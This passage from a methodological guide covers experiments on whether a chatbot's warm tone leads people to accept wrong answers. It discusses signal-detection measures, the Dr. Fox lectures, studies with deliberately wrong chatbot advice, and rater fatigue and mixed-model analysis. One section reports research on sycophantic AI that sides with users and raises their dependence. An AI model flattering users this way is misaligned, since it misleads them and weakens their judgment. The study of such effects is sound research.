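Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two curves. It is zero when people accept right and wrong answers equally often. The acceptance threshold, c, is negative when people tend to accept answers, positive when they tend to reject them and zero when they have neither tendency.

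Suppose people accept 80% of neutral answers that are right and 40% of those that are wrong. Since *z*(0.80) = 0.84 and *z*(0.40) = −0.25, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and c is −½ (0.84 − 0.25), or about −0.29. Warmth could change these figures in different ways:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Warm, lower threshold | 88% | 52% | 1.12 | −0.61 |
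| Warm, hidden errors | 80% | 55% | 0.72 | −0.48 |

When people accept 88% of correct warm answers and 52% of wrong ones, they accept 12 percentage points more errors than with flat answers. They can still tell right from wrong equally well, but they are readier to accept any answer. When they accept 80% of correct warm answers and 55% of wrong ones, they accept more wrong answers than with flat answers but no more correct ones, and their ability to tell right from wrong falls by about a third. Their threshold for accepting an answer is also lower, because they accept more answers overall.

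The two warm results look alike if a researcher tests only wrong answers, because acceptance of errors rises by 12 points in one and 15 in the other. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers can also mislead. It shrinks from 40 points to 36 even when only the threshold moves, because a figure already at 80% has less room to rise.

A lower threshold can improve or worsen decisions, depending on how often the chatbot is right. If half of its answers are right, people in the neutral group decide correctly 70% of the time, and lowering the threshold as in the table reduces this to 68%. If 90% are right, lowering the threshold raises correct decisions from 78% to 84%. Hidden errors make decisions worse in both situations, reducing the share that are correct to 62.5% and 76.5%, respectively.

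Some people accept too little advice. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI's answer differed from their first judgment, people switched to it in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and reluctant to change their minds. A warmer tone might have helped them if it lowered their threshold for switching and changed nothing else.

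*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on the ratio of true to false statements and on what is at stake with each. If nine statements in ten are true, but nine times as much is at stake with a false one, the two ratios cancel and a neutral threshold is best. In that paper, a hit means catching an error, the reverse of Berger and colleagues' definition. The reversal leaves d′ unchanged but changes the sign of c, so researchers should always report which definition they used.

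In a small experiment, d′ can also be infinite, as it is when someone accepts all three right answers (*H* = 1) and rejects all three wrong ones (*F* = 0). Researchers usually fix this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. That person's *H* becomes 3.5/4 = 0.875 and *F* becomes 0.5/4 = 0.125, for a d′ of 2.30. Three answers of each kind still give only a rough estimate of one person's d′, so the researcher has to combine data from many people. If all the decisions were independent, the researcher would need about 400 in each of the four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d′ from 1.09 to 0.72.

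The calculation can't show why the threshold moved. Warm wording may make people less demanding, or it may make every answer seem more likely to be true by the same amount, as a halo effect could. Either would raise acceptance without changing how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The Dr. Fox lectures

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly studied a spoken version of this problem. They hired an actor to play "Dr. Myron L. Fox," a supposed authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. As Knight (1977) recounts in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the actor gave a warm, funny and well-delivered lecture on game theory and medical education. The content was nonsense, full of contradictions and irrelevant references, but each of the three audiences gave more favorable than unfavorable responses.

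The original Doctor Fox study resembles an experiment with only a warm, wrong answer. It had no dull lecture or sensible one for comparison, so the favorable ratings may have had little to do with the delivery. Ware and Williams (1974) added these comparisons in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*. They filmed the same actor giving three versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory, with 26, 14 or 4 teaching points. He delivered each version twice, once expressively, with enthusiasm, humor and friendliness, and once dully. The researchers randomly assigned students to the six lectures and analyzed the responses of 207, who rated their lecture and took a 26-question test.

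| Delivery | Measure | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | Rating | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Expressive | Test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Dull | Rating | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Dull | Test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was dull, students rated the lecture with the most content about 14 points above the one with the least, or roughly 1.1 standard deviations. When the delivery was expressive, the difference was 4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, and wasn't statistically significant. The change in content's effect between the two deliveries was statistically significant. Expressive delivery raised the ratings and made them a poorer guide to content, which is the pattern we would expect if warmth hid errors.

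Students also scored higher on the test after the expressive lectures. Those who heard 4 points delivered expressively did as well as those who heard 26 delivered dully. Ware and Williams couldn't tell whether the students had learned more or had just tried harder on the test, but in either case the lively delivery did more than fool them.

The emptier lectures left material out instead of stating falsehoods, so they differ from answers with planted errors. Ware and Williams filled the time with stories, unrelated examples and circular discussion. A student may not notice that 22 teaching points about biochemistry are missing but still notice a false statement about something familiar. Ware and Williams also varied the lecturer's voice, gestures and humor, which written answers can't fully reproduce.

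Marsh and Ware (1981) narrowed the finding in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, which reanalyzed data from two of the experiments and separated the ratings into five factors. Among students who had an incentive to learn, as they would in a real class, expressiveness affected only ratings of the instructor's enthusiasm. Content affected test performance and ratings of the instructor's knowledge. Among students with no incentive, expressiveness had more influence than content on every factor and on the test.

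A tone experiment can produce a larger effect because participants have no reason to care whether an answer is right. Paying them for correct decisions makes the test fairer. Asking separately about friendliness and accuracy also helps, since people may give a higher overall rating just because they noticed the warmth.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, returned to the original film and found favorable ratings in every sample of students they tested, even after checking for a tendency to agree with questionnaire items and for the influence of the speaker's prestige. But when asked directly, the students didn't believe they had learned anything significant and had simply enjoyed the lecture. Similarly, a high rating for a warm, wrong answer doesn't show that the reader believed the error, so researchers who plant errors have to ask readers about the false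 statement itself.

### A warm chatbot that is wrong half the time

*The Decision to Verify* measured whether people accepted specific answers. Yazan and colleagues recruited 231 people online and kept 199 after excluding those who failed attention checks or showed little effort. They randomly assigned each person a warm or a neutral chatbot for six multiple-choice questions. The chatbot answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly.

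Each question had four options and carried a small reward for accuracy. The chatbot's answer was already on the screen, and participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. They could question the chatbot, click a button for a web search or consult any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The experiment measured what people concluded after any checking they chose to do, which is closer to everyday life than judging a text alone.

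Agreement means the participant chose the chatbot's answer. The estimates below are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of agreeing or being accurate. A positive estimate means agreement or accuracy was higher with the warm chatbot.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth | Standard error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | 0.33 | .030 |
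| Agreement when the chatbot was right | 0.66 | 0.35 | .057 |
| Agreement on all questions | 0.47 | 0.27 | .077 |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.30 | .347 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.18 | 0.15 | .225 |

An effect of 0.72 roughly doubles the odds of accepting a wrong answer, so someone who would accept one from the neutral chatbot half the time would accept it from the warm one about 67% of the time. The effect of 0.66 would raise acceptance of right answers from 80% to 89%.

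Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance by making people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it is wrong. They suggest that people became uncertain when they found conflicting information, and that warmth then influenced them to side with the chatbot without their noticing. They acknowledge that agreement also rose when the chatbot was right, but emphasize the increase for wrong answers because only that increase was statistically significant.

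But the two estimates are almost the same. One has a p-value just below .05 and the other just above it, which is no evidence that warmth affects wrong answers more. The estimates differ by 0.06. If they are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −0.9 to 1.0, so the experiment is compatible with a large difference in either direction. Yazan and colleagues didn't include an interaction test, which would have compared the two effects directly.

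Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that warmth makes people more willing to accept answers in general, with little change in their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. That would still be overreliance in the sense of accepting more wrong answers. But the same people would also accept more right ones, and a developer would weigh that tradeoff differently than if warmth specifically hid errors.

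The accuracy results fit this interpretation. Across all six questions, people with the warm chatbot were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth reduced the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 25%, but the confidence interval runs from a 58% reduction to a 35% increase. Agreement can also rise without a loss of accuracy, because each question had three wrong options and some people who accepted the warm chatbot's error might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

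The evidence that warmth increased agreement at all is fairly weak. Yazan and colleagues had predicted that warmth would raise agreement with the chatbot's answers, but the most direct test, using all the questions, gave *p* = .077. They also tested whether warmth affected messages to the chatbot and visits to AI and other websites, and found no significant effects. With this many tests, one result at *p* = .030 isn't very surprising.

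The statistical models also adjust for things that people reported or did after they started using the chatbot, including their confidence, how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot and how many websites they visited. Perceived difficulty was the strongest predictor of agreement with wrong answers. If warmth made the questions seem easier for the chatbot, adjusting for perceived difficulty has the same drawback as adjusting for length. A simple comparison of agreement rates would avoid this problem.

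The suggestion that warmth influences people without their noticing is plausible but untested. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them described it as a drawback. The students who watched Nisbett and Wilson's films also failed to recognize what had influenced them. But people would also rarely mention warmth if it had no effect on them.

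### Advice from a fellow health worker

A study in rural India found a much larger effect, but the chatbots it compared differed in much more than tone. For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) interviewed 61 community health workers, known as ASHAs, who advise families on topics such as pregnancy and vaccination. They showed the workers screenshots of four chatbots: one was neutral, one quoted statistics about what other ASHAs did, one spoke like a friend who knew other ASHAs, and one used the formal voice of the health department.

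Each worker saw four pieces of advice, two on routine questions and two on situations where official advice was hard to follow, such as when a family opposed a hospital birth. Half of the advice was wrong. The workers said whether they would follow each piece. At the end, the researchers told them that some answers had been deliberately false and that the messages attributed to colleagues and the health department were not real.

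The table shows how often workers said they would follow the advice of three of the chatbots:

| | Routine, right | Routine, wrong | Difficult, right | Difficult, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| Friend | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

For routine questions, workers accepted 90% of the friend's wrong advice but only 75% of its right advice. The percentages imply small counts, with workers accepting 18 of 20 wrong answers from the friend and 10 of 18 from the neutral chatbot. This increase was statistically significant (*p* = .025). Workers were also worse at telling right advice from wrong with the friend, and the friend's figures, taken literally, mean that they did worse than chance, but this decline was not statistically significant (*p* = .095).

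Wadhwa and colleagues report the same regression estimates for the difficult situations, which must be a mistake. Workers accepted all of the friend's wrong advice there, and an ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for a group in which everyone accepts the advice. The percentages still suggest a large effect on whether workers accept wrong advice.

Wadhwa and colleagues describe the four chatbots as having identical informational content, but the friend chatbot gave an extra reason to believe its advice. When asked about the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, the neutral chatbot said to give it at birth, or within the first year if missed. The friend attributed the same advice to "Radhika, an ASHA in your area," which adds the claim that a local colleague recommends it. In the difficult situations, the neutral chatbot's wrong advice was to stop persuading a family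 that disagreed, while the friend reported that a colleague had stopped.

Some workers treated these reports as evidence. One said that if "another ASHA here does it, then I believe it must be right." Another was confused by false advice about a missed vaccine and wondered whether the rules had changed, but accepted the advice because a colleague had supposedly given it too. These workers were responding to what the chatbot claimed, and their reasoning would have been sensible if the colleagues had been real.

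Tone may have contributed too. A worker who already knew the answer to a routine question said that when the chatbot confirmed it "in a friendly way, I didn't stop to think." Interviews can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of testimony, especially since the chatbots also differed in their names, pictures and introductory messages.

The health department's results are similarly ambiguous. Workers said the formal style made them slow down and compare the advice with their training. But a false statement about official guidelines may also be easier to detect, because the workers had studied those guidelines, while they could not check whether an unnamed colleague had really stopped counseling a family.

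A researcher could vary tone and testimony independently to separate their effects. The flat advice "Give the vaccine at birth" could appear alone or with "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, recommends this." Each version could have a warm counterpart that begins "I hope your visits are going well today!" Writing each of these with right and wrong advice would make eight versions, all with the same name and picture. Comparing the warm and flat versions without Radhika's recommendation would show the effect of tone alone.

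## Raters, rating tasks and fatigue

The researcher has to decide which versions each rater reads. In a between-subjects design, each rater sees only one tone. In a within-subjects design, each rater sees several, and the researcher compares the same person's ratings of warm and neutral answers. Some people rate everything highly, but this raises their ratings of both tones and doesn't affect the difference between them.

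Asking each person about both versions can make the estimate much more precise. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, asked people whether they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor," with about half seeing each wording first. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalyzed the answers of 453 people. In the first answers alone, the word "welfare" lowered support by 0.289 points on a three-point scale, with a standard error of 0.070. Using both answers gave an estimate of 0.278 and a standard error of 0.033. Matching that precision with first answers alone would take more than four times as many people.

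In a tone experiment, someone who reads two versions of the same answer can see that only the tone has changed. They may favor the warm version because they think the researcher wants them to, or give both the same rating because they think tone shouldn't matter. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* reviews the first problem and concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with it. Where doubts remain, researchers can bound the effect, for example by telling one group that they expect higher ratings for warm answers and another that they expect lower ones, then measuring how far the ratings move.

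### Carryover

Reading one version can also change how people rate the next. Suppose warmth adds 0.2 points for someone who has read nothing else. The warm version seems especially kind after the neutral one and gains another 0.3, while the neutral version seems curt after the warm one and loses 0.3. The first ratings correctly give an effect of 0.2, but the second ratings give 0.8, and averaging the two gives 0.5.

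In Liu and Zhang's notation, the combined estimate is

τ + δ/2

where τ is the true average effect and δ is the carryover gap. Here, δ is the average change in the second rating caused by reading the neutral version first, minus the change caused by reading the warm one first, or 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6. Carryover does no harm if it is the same in both orders. If people simply rated whatever they read second 0.3 points higher, δ would be zero.

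Carryover can also shrink an effect, because people who remember their first rating may repeat it to be consistent. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six political experiments with 13,163 American adults, some of whom answered once and some repeatedly. Effects were slightly smaller among those who answered repeatedly. The paper still recommends repeated measurement for most purposes, since the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. But two nearly identical AI answers may make the repetition more obvious than two survey questions do.

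Researchers cannot safely combine first and second ratings just because a test finds no carryover. When Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first, the usual test did not detect the change. They advise researchers to explain why any such shift should be close to zero and to report how large it would have to be to overturn the result. The first ratings remain a valid between-subjects experiment regardless of what happens in later ones.

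### Rotating the tones

A compromise is to show each rater every item once, in a tone that varies from item to item and from rater to rater. With four items and two tones, the researcher randomly assigns raters to two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | Warm | Neutral |
| Item 2 | Neutral | Warm |
| Item 3 | Warm | Neutral |
| Item 4 | Neutral | Warm |

Group A rates warm versions of items 1 and 3 and neutral versions of items 2 and 4, while Group B rates the opposite versions. Every rater therefore gives two warm ratings and two neutral ones without seeing two versions of the same answer. Suppose warmth adds 0.2 points and Group A is 0.4 points more generous than Group B. The difference between the warm and neutral ratings is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for items 1 and 3, and 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 for items 2 and 4. The average is 0.2, so the difference in generosity cancels out. A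 study with three tones needs three groups and a number of items divisible by three.

Each rater should get the items in a different random order, so that warm and neutral answers don't alternate predictably. The raters' first ratings also then form a small between-subjects experiment, which the researcher can compare with the full results.

Raters still see both tones, so a neutral answer may seem colder after several warm ones. One annotator who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a similar tendency to give texts lower subjectivity scores after scoring several highly subjective ones in a row. This is one person's impression, but such a contrast would exaggerate the effect of tone.

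A company that plans to make its whole chatbot warmer should therefore consider showing each person answers in only one tone, as its users would see them. Yazan and colleagues did this in *The Decision to Verify*. This design kept the tone consistent, but it also meant that differences between people made the estimate of warmth's effect less precise.

### Ratings, choices and behavior

Rating one answer at a time resembles ordinary use, since a chatbot's user normally sees a single reply. Separate scales for accuracy and friendliness can also show whether warmth changes perceived accuracy or only perceived friendliness. But people may use the scales differently, so two raters with the same opinion of an answer may give it different scores.

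Choosing between two answers side by side avoids this problem and takes less time. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators evaluated texts that the researchers had designed to differ in quality. A choice took a median of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 minutes for scoring with an expert-written rubric. The choices also recovered the intended quality differences better, with annotators picking the higher-quality text 66.9% of the time. Rubric scoring is slower than a simple rating, so a tone experiment that replaced simple ratings with choices would probably save less time.

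A forced choice can make a trivial difference look important. If every reader finds the warm version slightly better, it wins 100% of the choices. Readers also see the two versions together, which reveals the purpose of the experiment. A scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B," with "no clear difference" in the middle, at least lets readers report a weak preference or none. Side-by-side choice is still the natural measure for studying how tone affects preference labels.

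Neither measure shows what people would do. Someone may rate a warm answer highly and then ignore its advice, so experiments on reliance should record behavior, such as whether people change their own answer or check a source. Yazan and colleagues logged page visits with their browser extension. Asking people about their searches after each question would have lengthened the survey and relied on them to report accurately.

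Habit can hide the effect of tone on whether people check answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. People who always or never check give almost no information about whether warmth makes checking less likely. Harder questions or a small cost for each search might make more people decide question by question whether to check.

### The order of questions

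Raters who are asked about warmth before accuracy may focus on the tone and carry that impression into their accuracy rating. Such order effects have varied in size in experiments on hate speech. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. In the paper's own experiment, with 917 annotators and 3,000 tweets, the figures were 29.6% and 28.2%.

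The layout also affected the labels. When both questions appeared on one screen, annotators labeled only 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech. A researcher who changes the layout during an experiment could therefore mistake its effect for an effect of tone.

Experiments should measure the main outcome first, on its own screen. Yazan and colleagues asked about the chatbot's warmth only after participants had finished all six questions. This keeps the warmth question from influencing the earlier answers, but it gives one overall impression instead of a warmth rating for each item. A halo effect may also run in the other direction, since people who found the chatbot useful may remember it as warmer. Having separate raters judge warmth, as in the manipulation check, avoids both problems.

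### What fatigue does to ratings

Tired raters may stop paying attention and choose at random, or give every answer a 4. Either habit shrinks the measured effect of tone. If warmth raises an attentive reader's rating by 0.4 points, but a quarter of the ratings are unrelated to the text, the average difference falls to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Random choices also move preferences toward an even split. If 60% of attentive readers prefer the warm version and a quarter of all choices are random, raters choose the warm version only 57.5% of the time.

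Milder fatigue may only make raters less consistent. A rater who still reads every answer but wavers between scores of 3 and 5 adds noise without changing the average difference of 0.4 points. But if the noise increases the standard deviation from 1 to 1.25, the standardized effect falls from 0.4 to 0.32, and the experiment is more likely to miss it.

Fatigue can also enlarge the effect by making people rely on surface cues. A rater who reads "I'm so sorry" and skims the rest is judging mostly the tone. Suppose warmth adds 0.4 points for careful readers and 0.8 points for those who skim. If half of the raters start to skim and the other half answer at random, the average effect is still 0.4 points. A steady tone effect therefore doesn't prove that raters are still reading carefully.

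Some people skim even in short sessions. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people chose the more helpful answer from each of ten pairs, moving the mouse over blurred text to reveal it. They rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped increasingly toward the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose.

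The blur makes reading slower and less natural, so people may skip more or less on an ordinary page. Still, if a warm version opens with sympathy and has a planted error near the end, readers who skim will see the warmth and miss the error. Agreement between raters may not reveal this problem. In the same study, people who agreed with each other had looked at 58% of the words, and people who disagreed, 57%.

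### Evidence of declining quality

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by a form of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. They also sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to less than 9 by the sixth batch. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches.

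The evidence of fatigue is weaker than it looks. Raters sped up mostly between the first two batches, while agreement was stable, so practice may explain this. The longer runs are also close to what chance would produce. If the labels in the final dataset were in random order, the average run would be about 1.6 tweets.

Another possible explanation is the timing of the work. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those labeled more than a day apart. Later batches stretched over more days, partly because of tests and deadlines, so the effects of fatigue, scheduling and distraction are hard to separate. The near-perfect agreement on tweets labeled within a minute might also mean that the students sometimes worked together, although they were supposed to work independently.

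Random assignment gives better evidence about the effect of position. Some of Kern and colleagues' annotators judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and then the same tweets for offensive language, while others did the reverse. Annotators found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets when that task came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Both groups judged the same tweets, so differences between tweets can't explain the drops. Fatigue could explain them, but so could having just judged the same tweets for a different label.

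Yazan and colleagues likewise attribute a drop in chatbot queries on later questions to survey fatigue. None of these studies tested whether fatigue changes the effect of tone, so researchers have to check this in each tone experiment.

### Keeping raters attentive

Short sessions are the simplest protection against fatigue. The ten pairs in de Langis and colleagues' study averaged 300 to 350 words each, counting the prompt and both answers, so the full set came to more than 3,000 words. Researchers should limit sessions by the amount of reading rather than the number of items. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) also suggests breaks and higher pay.

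Random order spreads raters' fatigue across tones and items but doesn't reduce it. Having people read an answer one paragraph at a time can discourage skipping. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and also disabled copying and pasting.

Attention checks should cover content that every version shares, such as the temperature in a recipe. Some should cover the end of the answer, as de Langis and colleagues suggest. The checks can also affect behavior. Yazan and colleagues asked after every question which option the chatbot had chosen. By the second question, participants knew the check would come again and may have given the chatbot's answer more attention than they otherwise would.

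Repeating an item near the end of the task shows how consistent a rater is. The repeat must be in the same tone, since a different tone would reveal the purpose of the experiment. If someone gives an answer a 5 at first and a 2 later, at least one rating is unreliable. Identical ratings are less informative, because the rater may have remembered the first one or given everything the same score. The researcher should leave repeats out of the main analysis.

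To test whether the tone effect changes during a session, the researcher can plan a regression such as

rating = *a* + *b* × warm + *c* × position + *d* × warm × position

where "warm" is 1 or 0, as in the regression for length, and "position" is 0 for the first answer, 1 for the second and so on. The effect of warmth on the first answer is *b*, and it changes by *d* with each further answer. If *b* is 0.30 and *d* is −0.01, the effect falls to 0.11 by the twentieth answer.

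If the effect of tone shrinks as raters work through the answers, that suggests they have stopped paying attention. If it grows, they could be relying on surface cues, but they could also be comparing each answer with earlier ones, which they can't do with the first answer. The researcher can test for this contrast effect by checking whether ratings depend on the tone of the preceding answer. If a neutral answer scores lower after a warm one than after another neutral one, contrast is the more likely explanation.

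### Excluding raters

Researchers often remove people who fail attention checks or answer carelessly. As with faulty items, they should set the rules for this before anyone sees the results. Belem and colleagues set theirs in advance and excluded 3 people for spending too long away from the screen, 1 for fast, uniform answers, and 5 for failing an attention check.

Even an exclusion rule chosen in advance causes bias if tone affects who breaks it. Yazan and colleagues excluded people who chose the chatbot's answer to every question and finished in under 300 seconds. These people may not have been trying, but they may instead have been strongly affected by the chatbot's warmth, since the experiment tested whether warmth makes people agree with a chatbot without checking.

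Suppose 100 people use each chatbot, and 50 accept a wrong answer from the warm one while 40 accept it from the neutral one. Ten people in the warm group and four in the neutral group accept everything quickly, including the wrong answer. Excluding them leaves 40 of 90 people (44.4%) accepting the wrong answer in the warm group and 36 of 96 (37.5%) in the neutral group. The effect falls from 10 percentage points to about 7 because excluding them removed more of the people whom warmth had influenced.

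Excluding raters who fail attention checks can bias a comparison between warm and cold answers. Kühne, Fauth and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression*, showed people a video of a practitioner giving a diagnosis either empathically or unempathically. Viewers reported more engagement with the empathic video (4.69 out of 7, compared with 4.11). If bored viewers fail more checks, exclusions will leave an unusually diligent group in the unempathic condition. In a study of whether raters notice errors, that group could catch more of them, making warmth look harmful even if it has no effect.

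Checks before the first answer can't cause this bias, since no one has encountered the tone yet. For later checks, researchers should report the number of failures in each tone and include everyone in the main comparison. If excluding people changes the result, they should report both analyses.

### Choosing the raters

Crowdworkers are quick to recruit in large numbers and suit everyday questions. Experts are better at judging whether an answer is correct, so they should check the content before the experiment. They are less useful for estimating how tone affects the public, because a doctor who spots a medical error at once can't show whether a worried patient would notice it. An experiment on preference labels should use the kind of people who supply those labels.

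Most raters have to imagine being the user. A rater who isn't in distress may find little meaning in "I'm sorry you're going through this", and one with no stake in the advice may follow it too readily. Cheng and colleagues ran two relevant experiments, although they varied stance rather than tone. In one, 804 people imagined being in a conflict described in writing and read an AI answer that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot.

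The table shows the estimated effect of the supportive AI on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's view of the conflict were at least twice as large when they imagined it than when it was their own, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about their own lives. The effects on their ratings of the AI differed much less, and that difference could be due to chance. Imagined problems may therefore be a tolerable substitute for real ones when a study measures ratings of the answer, but a poor one when it measures what people would do next.

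The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments differed in other ways. People with an imagined conflict read one message about a situation in which most observers had blamed the user, while people with a conflict of their own had eight rounds of conversation about more ambiguous disputes. A better test would be to recruit people with similar problems and randomly assign them to judge answers about their own problem or someone else's.

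Finding people with the right problem is hard. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people for the experiment on real conflicts and turned away 881 who didn't report a similar enough conflict. Kühne and colleagues recruited through the German Cancer Society, self-help groups and personal contacts, among other channels, and got 65 people who had or had had cancer and 71 with experience of depression or another mental disorder. A sample of that size can reliably detect only medium or large effects.

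Even these participants watched an actor receive a diagnosis instead of receiving their own, because the researchers considered it unethical to manipulate how practitioners speak to real patients. Studies of written answers to less serious questions can come closer to a real exchange, because participants can submit questions they want answered. The researcher can prepare a warm and a neutral version of each answer, check them and randomly choose which to send. But this takes far more writing and checking than showing everyone the same items, because every question needs its own pair of answers.

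## Analysing ratings and preference labels

In a balanced experiment, subtracting the mean neutral rating from the mean warm rating gives a fair estimate of the effect of tone. This difference alone doesn't show how much the estimate might change with other raters or other items, and most of the analysis goes into measuring that uncertainty correctly.

### The basic model

Suppose raters score answers for accuracy on a seven-point scale, and every item has a right and a wrong answer in a warm and a neutral tone. The usual model is

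rating = β₀ + β₁ × tone + β₂ × correctness + β₃ × tone × correctness + rater + item + error

Here tone is ½ for warm answers and −½ for neutral ones, and correctness is ½ for right answers and −½ for wrong ones. Take these mean ratings:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Warm | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Warmth adds 0.6 points to wrong answers and 0.2 to right ones, so its average effect, β₁, is 0.4. Right answers score an average of 1.6 points higher than wrong ones, and this difference is β₂. The interaction, β₃, is the effect of warmth on right answers minus its effect on wrong ones, or −0.4. A negative interaction means that warmth raises the scores of wrong answers more, which narrows the gap between them and right answers.

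The meaning of β₁ depends on how the variables are coded. If the researcher codes neutral and wrong as 0 and warm and right as 1, β₁ becomes 0.6, which is the effect of warmth for wrong answers only. Someone who reads this as the average effect of warmth will overstate that average by half.

Compared with the others, the rater term is how generous a rater is, and the item term is how highly an item scores. Both are random effects, meaning the model treats these raters and items as samples from larger groups and estimates how much the members of each group vary. Tone and correctness are fixed effects because the researcher chose their exact categories and wants to compare them.

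The effect of tone can also vary. Some raters like warmth more than others, and sympathy may suit a question about a funeral better than one about a printer. The model therefore needs random slopes, which let the effect of tone differ by rater and by item. In the statistical language R, the full model is

`rating ~ tone * correct + (tone * correct | rater) + (tone * correct | item)`

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, generally recommend including every random effect that the design lets researchers estimate. If the software can't fit the model, they suggest dropping the higher-order terms that are least likely to matter.

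In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues let the average level of agreement vary by participant and by question, but they assume that warmth has the same effect, in log-odds, for every participant and on all six questions.

If people accept or reject answers instead of rating them, the researcher can use a logistic model or a probit model, whose interaction term is the change in discrimination.

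### Why four answers say little about answers in general

Four answers are too few to show how tone affects AI answers in general, just as four people are too few to estimate public opinion, however many questions each of them answers. A thousand raters can show very precisely how tone affects those four answers, but the effect might be different for another four.

The effect of tone probably varies from prompt to prompt. In votes on Chatbot Arena, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena's *Sentiment Control* suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me," where the user wanted an insult. In an experiment with only four prompts, one such request would distort the estimated effect of a cold tone.

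When each rater sees every item once and the tones rotate, a formula from Judd and colleagues gives the standard error of the tone effect. In slightly different notation, it is

SE² = 4σ² / (raters × items) + *s*ᵣ² / raters + *s*ᵢ² / items

where σ is the random noise in a single rating, and *s*ᵣ and *s*ᵢ are the standard deviations of the tone effect across raters and across items. More raters shrink the first two terms but do nothing to the third.

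Suppose σ is 1.2 points, *s*ᵣ is 0.3 and *s*ᵢ is 0.4. Two experiments each collect 4,000 ratings:

| Design | Standard error, ignoring item variation | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 raters, 4 items | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100 raters, 40 items | 0.05 | 0.08 |

If the experiment with four items found a tone effect of 0.4 points, a researcher who ignored item variation would calculate that the effect was ten times its standard error and consider the evidence overwhelming. The correct analysis would be inconclusive, because the 95% margin of error is about 0.65 points. The margin is this wide partly because four items give only a rough estimate of how much items vary.

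Items on which tone has an unusual effect can distort the results in this design. Items that everyone rates highly do not, because each one appears in both tones and its general popularity cancels out.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) called the failure to allow for variation between stimuli pervasive but largely ignored. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli. They also describe giving different groups different items, so that a study can use more items without giving anyone more to read. For example, if 30 people are split into three groups of ten and each group judges a different set of 15 items, the experiment covers 45 items instead of 15.

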